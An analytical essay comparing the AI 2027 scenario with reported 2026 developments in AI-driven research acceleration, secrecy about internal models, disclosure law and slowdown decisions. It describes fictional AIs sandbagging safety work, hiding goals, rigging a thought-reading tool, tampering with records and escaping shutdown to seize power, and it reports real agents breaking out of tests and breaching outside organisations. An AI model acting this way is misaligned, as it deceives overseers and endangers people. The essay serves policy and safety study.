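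These findings can be consistent with METR's because the data differ. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and to tasks AI does on its own, while Epoch's depends more on difficult mathematics. If he is right, Anthropic's index is the better guide to whether AI can speed up AI research, but a worse guide to progress in general. Both indices rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers, and progress on those may not carry over to open-ended work.

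### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but says other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives part of the reasoning, which is that a burst of hiring, a new store of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted so long. Anthropic redacted most of the remaining argument, so readers cannot check much of the basis for the 80% estimate.

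Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research, in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Employees told METR that the gains come mainly from AI assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. Anthropic was therefore still well short of an automated AI researcher in October 2026.

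Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. She widens this to 2 to 3 because both the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. She then assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, which makes algorithmic progress proportional to the square root of labour. Progress 2 to 3 times as fast therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Allowing for this, she estimates that the researchers must be working roughly 10 times as fast.

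By this estimate, each researcher does ten days of work per day. Anthropic staff gave a similar figure in informal polls. Those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because employees put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity gains are not the same as gains for the whole company.

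Cotra's result also depends heavily on weighting labour and experiments equally. If labour counted for a third and experiments for two thirds, the same calculation would require researchers to work 8 to 27 times faster, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Someone who thinks experiments are the main bottleneck therefore has to believe either that Anthropic's staff now work that much faster or that AI explains less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

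METR looked for bottlenecks and found no evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This is some evidence against Erdil and Barnett's prediction, made about the AI 2027 scenario, that a shortage of experiments would soon stop the loop from accelerating. It is not strong evidence, because METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and it says it is not confident in the conclusion.

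### Ahead of the story or behind it

METR's figure covers all progress, whereas AI 2027's multiplier covers only algorithmic progress. A rough conversion is possible if AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration throughout METR's range and if, as AI 2027 assumes, algorithms account for half of normal progress.

| Total pace relative to the past | Pace due to AI alone | Equivalent progress multiplier | When OpenBrain reaches it |
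|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low) | 1.2 | 1.5 | Early 2026 |
| 2 (central) | 1.8 | 2.6 | Late 2026 |
| 3 (high) | 2.6 | 4.2 | March 2027 |

The central estimate puts Anthropic about on schedule in October 2026, with a range from most of a year behind to about five months ahead.

The AI Futures Project draws a stronger conclusion from the same evidence. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's findings to estimate that AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, which it puts five months ahead of AI 2027. Some of the difference may come from the baseline, because METR compares Anthropic with its own past, while the multiplier compares a company with what it could do today without AI. After a year of rapid progress, the easiest improvements are gone, so unaided researchers would probably be slower now than they were in 2025. The true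 multiplier would then be higher than the table suggests. Either way, the 2026 evidence no longer supports the view that AI 2027's early multipliers were far too high, though it provides little evidence about the scenario's later multipliers of 25 and 50.

### How the authors' dates moved

The AI 2027 team had spent much of the intervening time moving its dates later. At publication, Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, since several team members expected automation to take longer than it did in the story.

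In June 2025, the blogger titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which criticised a model that extrapolated the length of task AI can complete. In one version, each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the one before, so an endless series of doublings would take only 10 times as long as the first (1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10). If the first doubling took six months, AI would be able to do tasks of unlimited length within five years, even if it could do only very short ones at the start. titotal objected that AI 2027 gave little justification for this curve, and that the curve made the forecast strangely insensitive to how capable current systems were.

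The mathematical point is correct, and the authors made corrections and later replaced the model. Some acceleration of this kind is still reasonable. Todd reports a common argument that the planning and error correction needed for tasks of several weeks should also be enough for tasks of several months, so later doublings should come more easily. But this argument gives no particular reason to choose 10%.

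*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by the AI Futures Project in early 2026, estimated that the quantities the group had forecast for 2025 were advancing at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. It judged most of the group's qualitative predictions to be on track.

Kokotajlo's medians show how far opinion moved within the project. The milestones differ, so the rows are only loosely comparable.

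| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | AGI | 2027 |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| Late 2025 | Full automation of coding | Late 2029 |
| Early 2026 | Full automation of coding | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

He first changed his forecast after Lifland and a colleague persuaded him that AI would take longer to get from good test scores to real research work. By November 2026 his forecast was back at the year in the title, having moved about two years later and then about two years earlier in less than three years.

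The forecasters deserve credit for publishing these revisions and giving reasons for them. The revisions also show that any single forecast date deserves little weight. In late 2025, the forecasters expected the automation of coding alone to take until about 2030, but a year later they expected AI to surpass human researchers altogether in 2027.

### The November 2026 update

The update came out on 10 November, and its full title ends with "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Its main milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which is reached when a company would rather rely entirely on its automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. All six authors think this will probably happen during 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts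 at virtually all tasks before 2028.

METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the change. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. Lifland and colleagues therefore tried several other methods alongside the model.

| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
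|---|---|
| AI Futures model, keeping only simulations that reach a pace of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's effect on research per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' self-reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |

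A simple model by Tom Davidson also points to 2027. In the model, superintelligence arrives in about a year if better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. Davidson's critics and supporters disagree mainly about whether it can, so a result that depends on that condition can't settle their disagreement.

The methods agree fairly closely, but they are far from independent. Most start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's figures about itself. One extends the staff polls that METR regarded as very weak evidence, and another extends the automation ratings that Claude models produced. If the real acceleration due to AI is closer to 1.3 than to 1.7, several of the dates should all move later.

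The earliest date, February 2027, also deserves the least confidence. The authors got it by discarding the more than 95% of simulations that failed to predict the present. In the remaining simulations, AI tends to already have very good research taste. In the middle case, its taste matches a typical human researcher's by September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with employees' description of AI as mostly an assistant. Also requiring that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 makes the forecast slower. The authors discuss why their model missed the acceleration but reach no firm conclusion, and they warn that their hurried analysis may contain errors.

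Most of the methods also extend a trend without modelling how further automation would steepen it and bring the date forward. Cotra, too, expects the acceleration to compound by default, and writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. AI 2027 describes the same loop. One year of faster progress cannot show whether progress will keep accelerating. A company can double its pace once and then stay at that pace if each further gain in AI ability only offsets the increasing difficulty of the problems.

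Lifland and colleagues' 2027 forecast assumes no substantial slowdown, and Anthropic has already announced a small one. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic's own documents are the only evidence for both the original date and the delay. Even if Anthropic keeps to these plans, they would shift a mid-2027 forecast by only weeks, which is probably less than the slowdown Lifland and colleagues had in mind. They call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and their forecast assumes that neither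 happens.

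## What the company keeps secret and who finds out

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled rests partly on three models that the public could not use. AI 2027 depicts a much larger gap between insiders and the public. For most of 2027, OpenBrain's staff and a few officials know about systems that Congress and the public have never seen, and most outsiders underestimate how fast AI is advancing.

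### How the gap opens in AI 2027

In the AI Futures Project's story, OpenBrain first withholds a model, Agent-2, in January 2027. Its safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to break into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection, although the team can't tell from its tests whether it would try to. OpenBrain cites these dangers as its reason for not releasing the model, but it also has a more self-interested reason, since it wants to concentrate on using Agent-2 for its own research.

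| Date in the story | Strongest model in-house | Strongest OpenBrain model on public release | Who learns of the in-house model |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Agent-1 | The immediate team, OpenBrain's leadership and security staff, a few dozen US officials, and Chinese spies |
| May 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-1 | The President and his advisers, who have seen an early version |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-3-mini | Close US allies, which get limited access |
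| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Agent-3-mini | OpenBrain's insiders; China already knows of the plans |
| October 2027 | Agent-4 | Agent-3-mini | Everyone, through a leak to the *New York Times* |

In February, OpenBrain voluntarily presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It reasons that the executive branch is the only actor that could still stop the company, and might find out anyway. Officials are most interested in the model's hacking ability. The President considers nationalising OpenBrain but decides only to add security requirements to its defence contract.

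China steals Agent-2 the same month, which gives DeepCent a model that can speed up its research. The White House responds by adding military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. By May, everyone working on the models needs a security clearance. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some non-Americans, people with suspect political views and people who sympathise with AI safety concerns. It fears that the last group might become whistleblowers. One spy remains at the company and keeps passing research secrets to Beijing until being caught through wiretaps in August. For several months, Chinese intelligence therefore knows more about OpenBrain's work than the British government does.

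OpenBrain had promised to share its models with the UK's AI Security Institute before deployment, but the company defined deployment as external release only, so it does not have to share Agent-2 or Agent-3, which it does not release. Real agreements have used similar terms. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to major new models before and after their public release. Such wording lets a company share a model earlier, but it sets no deadline for sharing a model that the company never releases.

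Independent evaluators also get access late. OpenBrain gives them Agent-3-mini one week before its release in July, and their first results suggest that the model could give amateurs dangerous help with biological weapons. By then OpenBrain has been using the stronger Agent-3 for four months.

The four-month delay hides roughly a year of ordinary progress, because OpenBrain's overall progress during those months runs at about two to five times the normal rate. By September the overall rate is about 25 times normal, so keeping a model secret for a single month hides about two years of ordinary progress. The leak in October therefore reveals a much more advanced AI than the one the public knows. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign allies realise that OpenBrain and the White House had been placating them with glimpses of obsolete models.

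*AI 2027* depicts this secrecy without recommending it. In October 2024, Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, a policy analyst who is generally more sceptical of AI regulation, proposed in *TIME* that companies should tell the public when they first observe a major new capability in a model, even if the model is still in development. They also called for whistleblower protections. Under the disclosure proposal, the public would have heard about Agent-2's abilities in January.

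### Secrecy as a safeguard and as a danger

Aschenbrenner worried about the opposite failure. He thought AI companies protected their research so poorly that China would soon obtain the main algorithmic breakthroughs behind AGI. He recommended cutting the most important data centres off from the internet, vetting staff strictly and limiting what each researcher could know. He also expected the core research team to end up in a secure facility, as part of the government project he foresaw.

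His proposal would let the government know as much as the company does, whereas in AI 2027 officials depend on what OpenBrain chooses to tell them. It could easily leave everyone else knowing less. The public in AI 2027 learns about Agent-4 only because someone gives an alarming memo to a newspaper, and a researcher who did that on a classified project could face criminal charges.

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a shorter narrative two months before AI 2027. In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), a fictional company called OpenEye uses a model called U3 to automate much of its research. People can no longer read U3's reasoning, and the model develops goals that it hides. OpenEye also relies on U3 to run its computer systems, so U3 can evade the company's monitoring from the inside before spreading elsewhere. It eventually helps start a war and releases biological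 weapons that kill most people. Clymer wrote the story to show what could go wrong, and it carries less weight as a forecast than AI 2027.

In his story, people lose control during internal use. Tests before public release would come too late, because U3 can do the decisive damage while it is still officially an in-house tool. AI 2027 has the same danger because Agent-4 handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity, but there the safety team notices that something is wrong.

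METR's *Progress Report* (2026) offers some evidence about the first step in Clymer's story. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone knowing. Such a deployment would fall far short of taking over a company, but the models METR examined were much weaker than U3. Outsiders without METR's access would have had little chance of assessing the risk.

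IFP (the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington) recounts how, in July 2026, copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a test environment, take over one of the company's computing clusters and attack outside services. One target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier.

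The public therefore heard about the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents had probably carried it out. AI 2027 mostly depicts a company that knows what its models can do and keeps it secret. A company can't disclose what it hasn't noticed, so disclosure rules depend on how well it monitors its own agents.

### How long companies have held models back

AI companies have always had some models that the public could not use. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after further work and testing. More recent examples vary in who could use the model and how much the company disclosed.

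| Model | Use before wider release | Length of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | OpenAI published test results in December 2024 and invited safety researchers to test it | About four months until release in April 2025 |
| OpenAI's experimental mathematics model | OpenAI announced a gold-medal score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems | OpenAI said in July 2025 that it would not release a model this good at mathematics for several months |
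| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic gave it to selected organisations in April 2026, mainly to find flaws in software | No general release at launch |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | In-house; training finished in July 2026 | Three to four months by early November, still unreleased |
| Anthropic's Models 3 and 4 | In-house; training finished between August and October 2026 | Up to about three months by early November, still unreleased |

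The last three names come from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that they are codenames given to METR and that Anthropic uses different ones internally. These models are the closest match to Agent-3, because staff were using unreleased models to build their successors. The gap for Model 2 had also reached about the same length as the one between Agent-3 and Agent-3-mini. At twice Anthropic's former pace, four months yield about eight months of ordinary progress. That is less than OpenBrain conceals by July 2027, but enough to mislead someone who follows only public products.

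The end of training is an imperfect point from which to measure the delay, however. A company may spend weeks on safety tests or on making a model cheap enough to sell, so a delay doesn't show that it is keeping the model for its own research. Even when a company releases a model promptly, it can clearly get more research out of that model than the public can, because it has far more computing power. thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who guesses that companies use something like 10,000 times as much compute with their AIs as members of the public do.

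Real companies have been less secretive than OpenBrain about having strong unreleased models. OpenAI announced its Olympiad result months before it planned to offer customers a comparable model. Anthropic published figures on how much of its research Claude leads, and invited METR to examine its data while preparing to sell shares to the public. Companies competing for investors and staff have good reasons to advertise success, which makes it less likely that a leading company could keep the existence of a model like Agent-4 secret for long, unless the government required silence.

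Companies are selective about what they advertise, though. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them internal, had breached three outside organisations during faulty tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Outsiders learned of the breaches at least three months after the first test. The disclosure came soon after OpenAI's incident, so it is weaker evidence of what companies would volunteer when there had been no recent incident.

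### What Anthropic showed METR and what it removed

Anthropic expanded METR's access in stages. For METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied a private supplement to its February 2026 risk report. The supplement contained an internal review, some results of monitoring for faster research, and details of a staff survey. METR also used a version of the report that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version.

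By the autumn, Anthropic was sharing much more. METR's staff could study the history of the company's algorithmic efficiency, its training compute, its spending on running agents, and which employees had contributed to which advances. They often met with two Anthropic researchers who worked on measuring the acceleration. Anthropic still withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and its interviews with METR excluded some topics.

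METR then gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. METR says that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions cover the analysis of possible bottlenecks and the detailed description of the data METR had seen. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

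In a statement printed by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic had made the right decision.

The second reason is serious because if other developers copied Anthropic's methods, the whole industry might speed up, which would worsen the risks METR was studying. But Anthropic would want to protect its methods even if safety were not a concern, and readers can't tell how much of the missing evidence would have helped a rival. According to Infobae, METR admits that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

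METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure about it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team. Some readers assume that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case, and they may be right. thezvi takes METR to be implying this, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Publishing everything would let others form their own view, but might not settle the question.

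METR's access revealed that Anthropic was less sure in private than it sounded in public that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that describing the speedup as "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but an official who read it could easily have thought that doubling was further away. Anthropic could have corrected that impression without revealing any research methods.

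METR is also less independent than a regulator would be. It relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, NDTV reports, but the companies give it free access to their models. Its assessment of Anthropic was by invitation and covered no other company.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, much as OpenBrain does in its agreement with Britain, but the act covers internal use separately. Its strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

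Such a company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company handles risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers, and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively in-house. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

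These summaries stay confidential. The company has to publish a report about a model only when it makes that model available to others. Under SB 53, OpenBrain would have had to give California officials a summary of any such assessment of Agent-2 and Agent-3, but it could have kept both models secret from the public until it released Agent-3-mini.

The incident-reporting rules also have gaps. A developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The theft of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so OpenBrain might not have had to report the theft of Agent-2. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring does count, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Agent-4's behaviour fits that description, but OpenBrain's executives considered the evidence inconclusive and could have argued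 that they had nothing to report. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is trivial for OpenBrain, which earns $35 billion in 2026.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. It doesn't give them the same protection if they go to a newspaper. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, including on internal use, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days.

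The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models mainly when a company puts them on the EU market. One of its recitals excludes a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

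Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model, including how they have used it, and expect to use it, to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This requirement covers automated research more directly than SB 53 does. But the report is normally due only when the company brings the model to market. The code would probably not cover Agent-4, which OpenBrain had not put on sale, unless regulators treated it as a new version of a model already available in Europe.

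### Proposals for closing the gap

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued for stronger rules in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). They worried that a misaligned AI could use its role in research to gain influence over its successors, and that a small group could use internal AI to gain great power before anyone outside noticed. They proposed that companies set rules for who may use an internal model and for what purpose, monitor it for scheming, and give an oversight board authority over its internal deployment. They also wanted companies to share essential information with selected outsiders, especially governments, and agree emergency plans with them.

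AI 2027 shows a weakness in sharing information only with selected officials. OpenBrain does this from early 2027, but the officials fear losing to China as much as the company does, so they mostly respond by tightening security. Information is more likely to change a decision if it also reaches people with different priorities, such as legislators or independent safety researchers.

IFP recommends that companies and industry bodies publicly share information about trends and risks in automated research, and that Congress pass laws on risk management, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. IFP also recommends giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year and the power to advise senior officials directly. One reason it gives is that a growing gap between internal and public models could give one company great economic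 power, or an advantage in hacking and persuasion. IFP calls these risks speculative, but thinks policymakers need better evidence than open letters and companies' private studies.

The same proposals include stronger protection for model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. This is compatible with disclosure, because a company can report what a model can do without giving anyone a copy. Research methods are harder to protect. In AI 2027, many of OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation, and even a result alone can show a rival which line of research is worth pursuing. Publishing test scores, incidents and the amount of work done by AI would usually give away less than explaining how the company got its results.

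Some evidence will still be too sensitive to publish. A law could require companies to show it to an independent evaluator and cleared legislators, and let the evaluator appeal to a regulator when a company removes something important. METR had no such appeal in November and could only tell readers that evidence was missing.

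## What triggers the decision to slow down

AI 2027 tells its readers in the September 2027 section whether Agent-4 is misaligned, but the people at OpenBrain who have to decide what to do about it don't know. The company's safety researchers have only a pattern of odd results, with "no smoking gun", as the AI Futures Project puts it. Tests by the older Agent-3 suggest that Agent-4 may be holding back on some safety research. Tools that give a rough idea of what a model is thinking about also keep raising alarms, but these tools are prone to false alarms, and AI models often behave strangely for harmless reasons.

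The researchers have also deliberately trained other models to be hostile, and found that further training doesn't reliably remove the hostility and that their tests don't reliably detect it. Agent-4's good results on ordinary safety tests are therefore weak evidence that it is safe. These findings don't show that Agent-4 is hostile, but they mean OpenBrain might not be able to tell if it is.

The researchers circulate a memo asking the company to stop using Agent-4 until they understand what is going on. They want Agent-3 to design a replacement that people can understand and trust, even if it is less capable. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but they consider the evidence circumstantial and fear that a pause would give the lead to DeepCent, which is two months behind, so they keep using Agent-4. A month earlier, OpenBrain and the government had agreed to set up an emergency shutdown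 system for any data centre where someone detected suspicious activity. The officials planning for a rogue AI mostly imagined one that would escape and seek protection from a foreign adversary. Agent-4 does nothing so obvious, and the warning signs lead only to tense meetings.

In October, a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress and the public are furious, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. The White House was already nervous about the speed of progress, job losses and OpenBrain's growing power. It expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of government representatives and company leaders. It also considers replacing the chief executive, but backs off when employees protest.

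### The arguments in the committee

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project now depends on a model that may be misaligned, and that continuing to trust it creates a serious risk of an AI takeover.

Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive. Some OpenBrain staff also think that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm while Agent-3 monitors it in secure data centres. The executives mainly argue that slowing down would sacrifice America's lead over China unless the government could sabotage DeepCent, probably with military strikes, or negotiate a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme and unlikely. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and better monitoring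 while work continues at almost full speed.

The argument about monitoring is weak, because Agent-4 is much smarter than Agent-3 and runs the company's cybersecurity. The argument about China is more serious, but it partly assumes that Agent-4 is aligned, which is what the committee is debating. If Agent-4 is misaligned, OpenBrain's lead may benefit Agent-4 rather than America.

How much evidence the committee should require depends on how bad its members think a takeover would be compared with losing the lead. Suppose they consider it five times as bad, a misaligned Agent-4 would certainly take over unless they slowed down, and slowing down would certainly lose the lead. Slowing down is then the better choice whenever the probability of misalignment is above 20%. A member who considers the two outcomes equally bad would never vote to slow down on this basis. The calculation also assumes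 that slowing OpenBrain would prevent a takeover, which it might not, since DeepCent's AI turns out to be misaligned too.

The executives may also be too quick to dismiss a treaty. Chinese diplomats approached the United States about one in August, and China has just joined the public calls for a pause.

In AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown branch and 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race branch. The evidence is the same in both branches, and two members changing their minds would reverse either result. The AI Futures Project attributes the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears, but both are also present in the race branch, so AI 2027 doesn't explain what would decide such a close vote. The AI Futures Project found the race branch more plausible, despite the matching margins.

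### What follows from each vote

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the shared memory that its copies use to coordinate. The copies then have to message each other in English, which people and weaker models can read. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, who question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its past research and find that the copies contradict one another. The researchers eventually work out that Agent-4 had learned a great deal about how AI models think and was hiding it so that it could make the next model loyal to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

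OpenBrain gets its proof because it has already restricted Agent-4. If the committee had insisted on proof first, it would probably never have got any.

In the race branch, OpenBrain changes Agent-4's written specification and retrains it a little. The warning signs disappear only because Agent-4 has become more careful, but the company's leaders conclude that they have reduced the risk. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests and gain power for it.

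OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November. Agent-5 is very good at office politics and knows what evidence would make the committee stop, so it ensures that no such evidence appears. It even builds a tool for reading AI models' thoughts that works in every test but wrongly reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. The safety team becomes more suspicious, but the company ignores its memos, as it ignored earlier ones. By now DeepCent is three months behind, and China offers major concessions in return for a mutual pause. The President refuses because America is winning.

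By the end of December 2027, senior officials rely on Agent-5 for advice. AI 2027 describes that month as probably the last in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control. During 2028, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart secretly cooperate while persuading their governments to build new weapons and vast numbers of robots. In 2029, the two countries agree to end the arms race and replace both systems with a jointly designed AI. The new AI actually serves the two AIs that proposed it, and it kills almost everyone in 2030.

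The committee has its best chance to act in October, while the evidence is still ambiguous. Each new model is better than the last at hiding what the committee needs to know, so waiting for stronger evidence is not the sensible choice it would normally be. This reasoning holds only if the models are hostile and good at deception, which the committee can't determine.

### What has to go right first

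OpenBrain slows down only if it notices in time that its AI is misaligned. The AI Futures Project considers it very plausible that nobody would catch an AI like Agent-4, and is unsure how hard a real company would look. Detection depends heavily on whether people can follow the model's reasoning. In the scenario, from March 2027, OpenBrain's models do much of their thinking in long lists of numbers instead of English. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the first AIs to automate research might still think mostly in readable English, which would make misalignment much easier to notice and the story more optimistic.

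Noticing the problem isn't enough to trigger a slowdown, because the company keeps using Agent-4 after the memo. Congress and the public get involved only after a leak, which also gives the White House a reason to create the committee. OpenBrain had already removed some of the employees it considered most likely to talk. If it had done this more thoroughly, there might have been no vote, unless officials had acted on their existing worries. The leak also happens in the race branch, so it can force a decision without determining the result.

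The committee can also slow American research by controlling only OpenBrain, because its American competitors are too far behind to take its place immediately. If two of them were only a month behind, the committee would have to restrain them as well, or slowing OpenBrain would mainly give them the lead.

Finally, Agent-4 has to remain under OpenBrain's physical control. It doesn't try to escape because it expects to gain more by appearing trustworthy and designing its successor than by running away and being noticed. AI 2027 acknowledges that this could be wrong. Designing a loyal successor might be too difficult, the punishment for a failed escape might be mild, and copies outside the company could act faster because they wouldn't need human approval.

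### When rivals are a month behind

A later scenario about superhuman AIs competing for control changes the last two of these conditions. It keeps AI 2027's dates, but OpenBrain now has two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each a month behind, and Agent-4 doesn't accept being switched off. A research fellow wrote the scenario with the AI Futures Project in 2026, and Kokotajlo and Lifland were heavily involved in choosing its events.

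An accident is the first thing to make any of the companies more careful. In early summer, a NeuroMorph model removes a safety check from hospital software to make it faster, and four patients die. NeuroMorph withdraws the model and raises the share of its compute that it uses for safety from 4% to 9%, but OpenBrain doesn't slow down.

When the memo about Agent-4 leaks in October, the government can get a second opinion from another company's AI. The President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, Elaris's model, to test each other. Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3. Human experts find the results ambiguous but think Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned. The President then orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down.

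The evidence isn't much clearer than in AI 2027, but America has less to lose by acting on it, because Elaris can continue with a model that is almost as good. Close competition can discourage a company from slowing down by itself, since its rivals would overtake it, but it can also make it easier for a government to give up one company's model.

Agent-4 survives its shutdown in America because it had expected to be caught and had let Chinese hackers steal a copy. DeepCent eventually freezes that copy, but by then Agent-4 has spread to computers around the world. It then makes itself publicly available and offers help to dozens of governments. More than a dozen countries start using it, and many demand that the United States halt its AI development. In December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if America continues.

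The United States and the other countries with enough compute to matter then agree to a treaty. Enforcing it means shutting down about 90% of the world's AI compute for the first few months. Fear of war has led to a much larger slowdown than evidence of misalignment did, but Agent-4 and DeepCent's AI stirred up that fear and negotiated the terms. The two AIs will receive three quarters of the resources of outer space under a part of the deal kept secret from nearly everyone.

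Closer rivals account for only some of these events. The scenario also assumes that alignment is slightly easier, that the US government is somewhat more competent, and that AI is better at manipulating people. Its author found it just as plausible that the treaty would collapse into world war, and chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to work out.

Competition in late 2026 looks more like this version than like AI 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, no American company is as dominant as OpenBrain, but China is further behind than the two months that worry OpenBrain's executives.

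### The companies' own pauses in 2026

AI companies paused some of their work several times in 2026. They made these decisions themselves, without a committee vote like the one in AI 2027, and usually had clearer evidence than that committee did.

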